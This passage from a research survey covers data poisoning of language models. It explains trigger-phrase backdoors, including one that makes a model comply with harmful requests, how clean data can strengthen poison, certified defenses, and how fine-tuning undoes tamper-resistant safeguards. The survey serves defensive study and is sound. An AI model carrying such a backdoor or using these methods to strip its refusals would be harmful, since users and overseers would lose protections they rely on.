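The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In a separate test that varied the poisoned share directly, using a different backdoor and a model with 6.9 billion parameters, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

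Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning with a more dangerous backdoor, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on how often the backdoor worked. The same was true for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the trigger, the Llama models continued to refuse harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned without poisoned data.

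Larger models may be easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible, even to very small amounts of harmful data.

This evidence has gaps. Souly and colleagues didn't check whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the usual safety training, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Some kinds of poison may also depend on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that changes a model's opinions, and attributes its strength to the percentage. It reports that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. That comparison alone doesn't show that the percentage is what matters, because 2,000 examples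 may already have been more than enough for the full effect.

### Do the theory and the experiments conflict?

The lethal dose conjecture puts a ceiling on how much poisoning the best defense can tolerate. Ordinary training falls short of the best defense because it has no step that detects suspicious examples or limits the influence of a small group of them. The finding that ordinary training fails after 250 poisoned documents is consistent with the conjecture, since a better method might still withstand many more.

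The value of n also depends on the input. It may be small compared with N for an everyday question, because the clean data contain plenty of relevant examples, but they may contain none for a prompt with an unusual trigger phrase. Suppose the phrase occurs in one clean document in a million, and a learner can learn how to treat it only from those documents. Then n is about a million, and even with ten million documents the conjectured tolerance is only on the order of ten. If the phrase never occurs in clean data, adding more clean data doesn't raise the tolerance, which is roughly what Souly and colleagues observed.

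The same reasoning applies to Kearns and Li's limit. In the spam example, the attacker had to match the number of clean newsletters, which was 500, but an attacker who invents a new newsletter has no clean copies to match. The filter's average error on clean mail stays low, as the theorem allows, because only the attacker sends the new newsletter.

Clean data contain evidence that a strange phrase rarely changes how a person should answer a question. A learner that drew this general lesson would need few examples to treat the trigger correctly, so the number of poisoned examples it tolerates could grow with N. The conjecture allows this, but the models that Souly and colleagues tested did not learn the lesson well enough to resist the poisoning.

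A percentage is a poor way for a developer to define the admissible set when backdoors are a concern. An allowance of 1% means 10 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000. If the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor works, an attacker with 1,000 is much more dangerous than one with 10.

### When clean data strengthen the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found several cases where poisoned examples had little or no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

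Their main experiment uses subliminal learning from number lists. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. A second copy trained on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary lists were written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. That copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

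The same pattern appeared with data unrelated to subliminal learning. One experiment used outdated bird names, which can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona. Another used a small image classifier and digits with a white patch in the corner, all mislabeled as 7s. The table shows how often the trained behavior appeared when the trigger was present.

| Experiment | Poison without the added clean data | Same poison with clean data added |
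|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| Bird names, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Patched digits of kinds never poisoned | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3-8B gave no German answers when Clarke and colleagues trained it on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The effect disappeared when they removed the names from all the prompts.

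Their explanation is that the poisoned data are ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael), so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly attributes German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and nothing shows when a user asks about something else. The clean examples contain the task without German, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as

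**L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).**

L is the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

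The experiments mostly indicate that the clean data have to resemble the poison. Clarke and colleagues tested this by training a model on examples of an assistant cheating on simple tasks under a system prompt instructing it to cheat. Developers sometimes add such a prompt during training so that the model won't cheat without it. When all 970 training examples were of this kind, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were of this kind and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Replacing the honest answers with general instructions gave 9.7%, and replacing them with school mathematics gave 6.0%. Under an ordinary system prompt the rate stayed near its original level, so a developer could easily have missed the change.

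For a fixed amount of data, the effect therefore peaks when only some of it is poisoned. With 30,000 number lists, Qwen3-8B answered in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and never when none or all of them were. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor, and extreme dilution weakened the backdoor. Gemma-3-4b-it, however, learned the behavior without any clean data when trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists.

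Clean data don't always strengthen poison. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean examples nearly eliminated subliminal learning, and results from Souly and colleagues in which adding clean data made little difference. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets always contained refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, in equal number to the poisoned examples, which may have already given the model the contrast it needed. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and mostly used LoRA, and nobody has yet shown how often clean data strengthen poison in larger models.

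The damage from one particular kind of poison can fall as its share of the data rises, but the worst-case damage can't fall as the attacker's allowance grows, because an attacker who may supply up to 1,000 poisoned examples can always supply fewer. A tester who trains on suspicious data alone, expecting this to show the most harm, could measure no effect and approve data that create a backdoor in the real training mix. An attacker who writes the whole dataset can include the clean examples too, so a search for the worst dataset has to vary both the clean and poisoned parts. A service that tests one customer's or supplier's data should test them together with whatever else the model will train on.

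## Can a training run be certified against bad data?

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor, but only a certificate could show that no other set of 100 would succeed. There are four main ways to produce one. Partition voting and differential privacy change the training so that no single example can have much influence. Abstract Gradient Training and mixed-integer programming calculate how far bad data could shift the result of a given training run. So far, only partition voting has produced certificates for text generated by a language model.

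### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example belongs to only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on how to answer a request, with 38 for the safe answer and 12 for another. The most an altered example can do is move one vote from the safe answer to the other. After 12 altered examples the safe answer still wins, by 26 votes to 24, and it takes a 13th to produce a tie. In general, if the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, no k alterations can change the outcome as long as

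**V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.**

The proof treats any model trained on even one bad example as completely under the attacker's control. It therefore works for neural networks whose training nobody can analyze, but it is pessimistic, since one bad example rarely has that much effect.

The way the data are split also matters. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in rotation, inserting one at the top would move every later example into a different part and change every model. Levine and Feizi's method instead assigns each example using a hash, a fixed calculation based on its content, so an insertion or deletion affects only one part. A replacement can affect two, because the new example may belong in a different part from the old one. The margin above would then cover 12 insertions or deletions but only six replacements.

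The developer can use the rule without having a clean dataset. If the models trained on the current, possibly poisoned data vote 38 to 12 for an answer, any clean version within 12 insertions or deletions would have produced the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have worked on models trained on clean data.

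The main disadvantage is that each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images when classifying handwritten digits, but against only nine when classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. Photographs are harder to learn from a small sample, so the votes are probably more divided. The number of alterations a vote can withstand is always less than half the number of models, and training more models leaves less data for each. Even so, if the lethal dose conjecture is true, no other defense can do better by more than a constant factor.

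Some newer methods train the voters on random samples. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also add random noise to the examples. This extends the randomized smoothing that Cohen and colleagues used for altered photographs. Rose and Oprea's certificates set separate limits on the number of altered examples, the size of the changes to inputs and labels, and the size of any trigger. A developer can therefore distinguish an attacker who changes many examples slightly from one who changes a few completely. The framework covers only classification and assumes that the attacker can't insert or delete examples.

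### Differential privacy

Researchers designed differential privacy to keep a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data were in its training set. It requires partly random training in which changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. This also limits the effect of a poisoned example.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derive the limit by turning the honest dataset into the poisoned one in k steps, changing one example each time. Each step multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so

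**probability after k alterations ≤ e^(kε) · probability before.**

The same inequality provably holds for the expected value of any nonnegative score, so it also applies to a harm score H averaged over the randomness in training.

Suppose ε is 0.1, and training on honest data produces a harmful model in 0.1% of runs:

| Altered examples | Largest possible multiplier | Bound on the chance of a harmful model |
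|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 70 | 1,097 | None, since the result exceeds 100% |

Applying the inequality to the harmless outcomes gives a limit of only 99.9% at 70 examples. With ε = 1, the limit is already that weak at seven examples. The inequality also implies that, when ε is 0.1, an attacker needs at least ln(10)/0.1 alterations, which rounds up to 24, to multiply the expected harm by ten.

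According to *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), the most prominent private training method is DP-SGD. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the result. A developer can calculate the level of privacy from the clipping limit, the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps.

DP-SGD satisfies a slightly weaker condition, which lets the probability of an outcome also rise by a small amount δ with each altered example. For a harm score between 0 and 1 that averages h on honest data, the bound that Ma and colleagues prove becomes

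**e^(kε) · h + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).**

With δ = 0.00001, the bound for 50 altered examples rises from 14.8% to 16.2%. Pure ε-privacy also guarantees that attackers can't make a harmful outcome certain if it was uncertain on honest data, however many examples they alter. Under the weaker condition with δ, this guarantee no longer holds once an attacker can alter enough examples.

The bound holds for models of any size, but a developer has to know the base rate to use it. Confirming a rate of 0.1% or less with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs. That might be feasible for a small fine-tuning job but hardly for a large one.

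Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner. The attacks worked once the attacker could poison enough examples, but did less damage than the theory allows. We can't tell from the experiments whether the guarantee is loose or better attacks exist.

### Enclosing every reachable model

After each training step, Abstract Gradient Training computes an interval for every parameter that contains the value training on any admissible dataset could have produced. It requires no voting or random noise.

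Suppose a trainer uses batches of ten examples and a learning rate of 0.1, and clips every entry of each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. An attacker can replace two examples in each batch. Each replacement can change a gradient entry by at most 2, so two replacements can change the batch's sum by at most 4 and its average by at most 0.4. After multiplying by the learning rate, one step can leave a parameter at most 0.04 from where the original examples would have put it. Over 100 steps, these direct effects can add up to 4.

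The total error can be larger than 4, because the method must also allow for the effect on honest examples' gradients in later steps. Clipping still limits the total, because no batch can move a parameter by more than 0.1. After 100 steps, two runs from the same starting point can therefore differ by at most 20 in any parameter.

The guarantee assumes fixed starting parameters, data order and training settings. Sosnin and colleagues need the clipping only when the attacker can insert arbitrary examples. If the attacker can only change existing examples by a limited amount, the method can analyze ordinary training unmodified. In their experience, the calculation usually adds less than twice the computation of normal training.

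They tested it on several small models:

| Task | What they trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | An informative limit on the error even if the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | A classifier using 32 features per image | Better than an earlier smoothing method when the attacker could flip few labels |
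| Detecting abnormal retinal scans | The last layer of a small image network | About 600 flipped labels in a batch of 6,000 before certified accuracy fell to its level before fine-tuning |
| Steering a car from camera images | The later, fully connected layers of the driving network PilotNet | A limit on the steering error that loosened as the number of alterable labels grew |

The retinal scan experiments also tested certification against backdoors, which has to allow for small changes to the test images. Allowing a change of 0.009 per pixel brought certified accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned training data. A certificate against backdoors therefore depends on how well the model resists altered inputs, as well as on its training.

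For the digits, partition voting gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training at every number of flipped labels. Its 3,000 models took about 20 hours to train, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. In an earlier paper on Abstract Gradient Training, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) also found no setting in which the method beat voting.

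The intervals are loose for two main reasons. The method assumes the worst replacement for each parameter separately, although no real pair of examples could be the worst for all parameters at once. It also allows for two bad examples in every batch, even if the whole dataset contains only two.

The 2024 paper reports that guarantees weaken as networks get wider and deeper, and that useful results often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds are especially loose for the standard loss for multi-class classification. A language model has many layers and picks each token from a vocabulary of around 50,000, so it combines the features this method handles worst. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the method could currently produce a useful bound for a language model.

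### What exactness costs

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove the looseness entirely by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimization problem. Some of its variables are continuous, such as the model's parameters, and others are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the attacker changes a given example.

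As the solver runs, it tracks the most damaging dataset it has found, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a proven upper bound on the damage from any dataset. When the two bounds meet, the solver has proved that no dataset is worse than the one it found. If it runs out of time first, the upper bound is still valid but may be higher than the true worst case.

The models in these experiments were single linear layers with about ten input features or fewer:

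| Dataset | Training examples | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | Replace 8 examples with arbitrary ones |
| Diabetes patients | 320 | Change 50 labels by up to 0.5 |
| Half-moons (artificial points) | 100 | Flip labels |

On the half-moons data, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack for up to five flipped labels, but not for six or more. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to flip six. The solver doesn't check every case, but its task still gets harder as the number of flips grows.

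Looser methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments. This was because the methods are loose, not because an attack ruined the models.

Exact solutions can also show what the best attacks look like. In the diabetes experiment, the attack was meant to keep the training loss as high as possible throughout. The best attack made the loss swing up and down, so that the model never settled. Researchers could use such solutions to check whether a faster search method finds attacks nearly as strong.

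The method is very unlikely to scale to language models in its current form. The optimization problem needs a separate copy of every parameter for every training step, so a model with one billion parameters trained for 1,000 steps would require a trillion variables, before counting the calculations inside the network. Problems of this type are also NP-hard, so solving time can grow much faster than the number of variables.

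### Certificates for generated text

Partition voting certifies a single choice, such as the label of an image, whereas a language model makes a long series of choices, and changing an early token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker published the first certificates for generated text in February 2026. They define two properties for a given prompt:

- A response is **stable** against k alterations if no change of at most k examples in the training data can alter any of its tokens, up to a stated length.
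- A response is **valid** against k alterations if no such change can make the model produce a specified harmful output.

Some certified defenses split the fine-tuning data into shards and fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each. The copies vote on the first token, add the winner to the text and then vote on the next. As long as the winner's margin in votes is wide enough at every step, poisoned data can't have changed the text so far, so the vote on the next token is certified too. The stability certificate ends at the first token whose margin is too narrow.

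To check validity, Ghitu and Wicker give the models the opening of a harmful answer and calculate how many alterations it would take to force the next harmful token. Forcing that token often takes many more alterations than just changing the response. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply, with 12 votes for "Sorry", 8 for "I" and none for "Sure". Moving two votes from "Sorry" to "I" produces a tie, so "Sorry" is stable against only one alteration. For "Sure" to win, the attacker has to take votes from both of the other tokens. After six alterations, "Sure" has six votes and at least one other token still has seven, so the reply is valid against six alterations.

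Their largest experiment tested an AI agent that chooses which outside tool to use for a task. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples with LoRA. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. That is almost the maximum that 500 votes can certify, so the copies must have voted nearly unanimously.

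The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A comparison with one model trained on all 50,000 examples would be more useful, because it would show how much splitting the data reduces accuracy. A certificate can also apply to a wrong tool call, in which case it guarantees only that poisoned data did not cause the error.

Running 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

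The other experiments used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ghitu and Wicker divided a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies into 20 shards, so no certificate for a single response could cover more than nine alterations. The table shows the share of test prompts for which they could certify the first token.

| Model | Stable, 5 alterations | Stable, 9 alterations | Valid, 5 alterations | Valid, 9 alterations |
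|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 45.5% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 9.6% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 22.5% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised stability at nine alterations to between 42% and 62%. Even with the run-off, the certified part of a response averaged only about eight tokens against one alteration and about one token against nine. The validity certificates lasted longer, averaging 20 to 25 tokens of the harmful answer against one alteration and eight or nine tokens against nine.

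An attacker who has to succeed on many prompts is weaker, because the same altered examples have to work for all of them. Ghitu and Wicker considered 100 prompts together and certified that at least 92% of the first tokens would remain valid if nine examples were altered. This guarantee covers the group as a whole and doesn't show which prompts are safe, so it gives little protection against an attacker who cares about only one.

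They also tried a real attack much larger than any certificate covered. It poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as a company or a politician. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the 20-model ensemble. Voting probably helped, but each model in the ensemble had only 250 training steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so the ensemble's models may have learned less of everything.

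The certificates also become stronger when all the models give the same stock reply. Ghitu and Wicker found that later parts of responses were sometimes easier to certify because the models had defaulted to a standard refusal, which was more likely with smaller shards. A strong certificate can come from models that learned little from their data, so a developer should report it with a measure of how useful the models are.

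The biggest limitation for bounding a harm score is that the certificate is valid only for the harmful outputs on a list. An attacker who can't force one dangerous sentence may be able to force another with the same meaning. Certifying the first token helps when a reply that starts as a refusal is likely to stay one, but a model can also start politely and then comply.

The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same base model, so a backdoor already in that model could influence every vote. Each certificate also applies to only one prompt. A developer can measure how many test prompts have wide margins, but those prompts won't include an attacker's secret trigger. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. If the system calculates a certificate for every response, a triggered prompt may produce a narrow margin, which would warn the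 user but leave the backdoor in place.

### When the attacker writes all the data

All of these methods suit a company that runs its own training and gathers data from many sources, only a few of which might be hostile. With partition voting, the company could put all of each contributor's data into the same part. A hostile contributor would then control only one vote, however many examples they supplied, unless they signed up under several names.

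The guarantees become useless when the attacker supplies the whole dataset, and they no longer apply when the attacker can change the training code:

| Method | Attacker writes every example | Attacker changes the training code |
|---|---|---|
| Partition voting, including for text | Controls every vote | Trains one model on all the data |
| Differential privacy | Can alter 1,000 examples out of 1,000, which at ε = 0.1 allows a multiplier of e¹⁰⁰ | Leaves out the noise |
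| Abstract Gradient Training | Leaves no honest gradients, so the intervals contain everything that clipped training can reach | Leaves out the clipping or trains for longer |
| Exact certification | Can choose the worst dataset of all, and the exact answer may be the highest possible harm | Runs a different training procedure from the one in the proof |

In the Abstract Gradient Training example, an attacker who writes every batch can move each parameter by up to 10 in either direction over 100 steps. Most parameters of a language model are far smaller than 1 in magnitude, so the bound is correct but rules out practically no model of that design, not even very harmful ones.

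The electricity experiment gave an informative limit even though the attacker could alter every example, but the attacker could change each one only slightly, so the dataset still resembled the honest one. Someone who chooses their own fine-tuning data has no such restriction.

Setting ε low enough to prevent harmful changes in behavior would also prevent useful changes of the same size. Suppose a customer's 1,000 examples are supposed to raise the probability of some useful behavior from 1% to 99%. The guarantee must then allow a probability to increase 99-fold when those examples replace other data, so e^(1000ε) must be at least 99 and ε at least about 0.0046. Because the guarantee treats all outcomes alike, the same ε also allows 1,000 harmful examples to raise the probability of a harmful behavior from 1% to 99%.

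A method that limits how much data can influence a model, regardless of what the model learns from it, can't rule out harm if customers can still change the model a great deal through fine-tuning. When a customer controls all the fine-tuning data, a useful bound would have to make harmful behavior harder to learn than useful behavior.

When a model's weights are open, a certificate still holds for the developer's own fine-tuning run, but it doesn't cover runs that other people start from the downloaded model.

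## Can training limit the damage that later fine-tuning does?

A developer who releases a model's weights can limit damage from later fine-tuning only by building the limit into the weights before release. The developer tries to train a model that learns harmful behavior slowly but keeps its useful abilities. A fine-tuning service has an easier job because it runs the training itself and can apply a safety constraint at every step.

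### A limit with a budget

Because no safeguard can survive unlimited fine-tuning, claims of tamper resistance come with a budget T, usually a number of training steps or tokens. In the notation for worst-case damage, the claim is

**H(A(θ₀, D)) ≤ h for every dataset D in S and every training procedure A that uses at most T steps,**

where h is the highest acceptable harm score. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare such claims to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating would mean little if it gave the time and left out the tools.

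A step count has the same problem. A thousand steps with 64 examples each use eight times as much data as a thousand steps with eight, and a higher learning rate moves the parameters further in each step. A useful claim has to state limits on batch size and learning rate along with T.

Like any upper bound, the claim needs a proof. In practice, developers run a few dozen attacks and report that none caused damage above h, which gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage.

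### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, the defense that lowered harm scores the most in TamperBench's tests of published models but left its model with about half of its measured ability. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then repeats a loop:

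1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for a short time, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attack on the copy worked.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would work less well, while keeping its performance on ordinary text.

The training objective is to

**minimize λ₁ · (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ).**

L_TR is low when an attack has failed, L_retain is low when the model still handles ordinary text as before, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Computing the exact gradient would require differentiating through every step of each simulated attack. TAR approximates it by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the parameters, computing the gradient for the attacked copy and applying it to the original.

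The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. When the researchers trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, it learned to make that loss spike for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of hazardous text worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. The post-attack scores are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

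| Subject | Undefended model | Best earlier defense, after attack | TAR, after attack | Other knowledge, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These are large improvements, but an attacker would use the best attack rather than an average one. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates it had not trained on. TAR also did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the undefended one.

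### What changed when others repeated the tests

The TAR paper originally claimed that the defense could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests with 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues used the published biology model and the original code to run three of those attacks five times each with different random seeds. Changing the seed was enough to make the defense fail. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

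Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers toward random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after training on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, which were always in the same order. Qi and colleagues reproduced this result with that order, but when they shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the learning rates tested.

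One run per attack is therefore too few. If an attack succeeds with one seed in five, a single test will miss it 80% of the time, while an attacker who tries ten seeds has an 89% chance of success. Qi and colleagues also got very different results when they used another implementation of the same training procedure, slightly changed its settings, or reworded the template for the test prompts.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often claim their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best result under outside testing is only around several hundred fine-tuning steps. Part of this gap may come from comparing examples with steps, since 10,000 examples in batches of 32 take only 313 steps. But TAR's resistance was originally reported in steps, so its drop under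 outside testing was real.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how many fine-tuning steps it took to raise a model's score on WMDP's biology questions above 60%. They tested each defense at five learning rates, with three runs at each. The table gives the average number of steps at the learning rate where the defense failed soonest.

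| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Score before attack | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48% | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20% | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 26% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 |

TAR lasted the longest of these, but 66 steps is very few. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model scored only 31% after 510 steps. Someone who had tested only that rate could have truthfully reported that the defense withstood 500 steps.

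### Leaving the knowledge out

Unlearning and TAR try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) instead removed text about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses) from the pretraining data, the text that a model learns from first. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

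Their filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of hazardous topics, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The "strong" version removes all flagged documents. The "weak" version also does this for most of the training, but in the final stage it uses a small classifier to keep flagged documents that are probably harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model and caused no noticeable loss of ability outside biology.

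O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models' hazardous knowledge stayed low for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as with the best defenses applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a finished model's activations when a hazardous topic comes up.

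This is the strongest published result of its kind, plausibly because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing facts, but can restore suppressed knowledge by undoing a small change to the weights. Whether an attack on a filtered model works then depends on how much good data the attacker has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and that real weapons-related data could be harder to assemble.

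In absolute terms, however, the tested budget of 300 million tokens is small, at about 0.05% of the tokens used in the model's original training. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with a seven-figure computing budget and specialist data, could do much more fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also used a single source of hazardous text and did not search for the data from which the model would learn fastest.

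An attacker may be able to put the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of teaching it to the model through fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer given the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, and a model connected to a search engine could often find such a passage by itself. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail these questions even with the abstract, but none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

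Rosati and colleagues also tested the strongly filtered model, which passed 60% after 126 steps at the highest learning rate but reached only 48% after 510 steps at a lower one. The 126 steps are not directly comparable with the earlier 10,000, because O'Brien and colleagues used stricter versions of the biology questions. On the questions that Rosati and colleagues used, the filtered model scored 41% before any attack, well above guessing. After the attack, it scored higher than the roughly 50% that O'Brien and colleagues' models were meant to reach without filtering. The attack may therefore have taught the model to handle multiple-choice questions better, as well as some biology. Even so, the retest is a good reason not to quote "10,000 steps" without the learning rate and the test.

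Results from other filtering projects are mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, removing an entire field of science tends to produce lasting ignorance, but removing a narrow scientific topic does not. They also cite gpt-oss, whose filter OpenAI found to have little effect, as evidence that the details of filtering matter. Precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much text they removed.

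O'Brien and colleagues attacked another project's models and found that filtering out toxic or generally harmful text had not made them consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which require no special knowledge. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* fit this explanation, since changing the pretraining text didn't prevent emergent misalignment after fine-tuning. Filtering may therefore limit how much dangerous ability an attacker can recover, but it probably can't protect a model's refusals.

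### Why an attacker can undo a slowdown

Other defenses leave the knowledge in place and try to make harmful training impractically slow. Rosati and colleagues studied the theory behind this approach. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, the number of steps that the best general gradient method needs in the hardest cases is on the order of

**√(2L · d² / ε),**

where L is the sharpest curvature of the loss, d is the distance from the released parameters to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is how close to the lowest possible loss the attacker has to get. A defender could try to increase d, but fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal, and earlier attempts to increase the distance did not work. Trapping the attacker in a bad solution is no more promising, because such traps are rare and finding them is computationally intractable. That leaves L.

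A defender can greatly increase the curvature of the loss without changing the model's outputs. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by p and then by q, both equal to 1, and the attacker wants to change a different parameter, r. The defender sets p to 1,000 and q to 0.001, so their product is still 1. With a squared-error loss, the sharpest curvature rises from 2 to about 1,000,000. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so the attacker now has to keep the learning rate below 0.000002. If the curvature in the direction of r is 1, halving the error in r takes about 350,000 steps, whereas one step would have been enough before.

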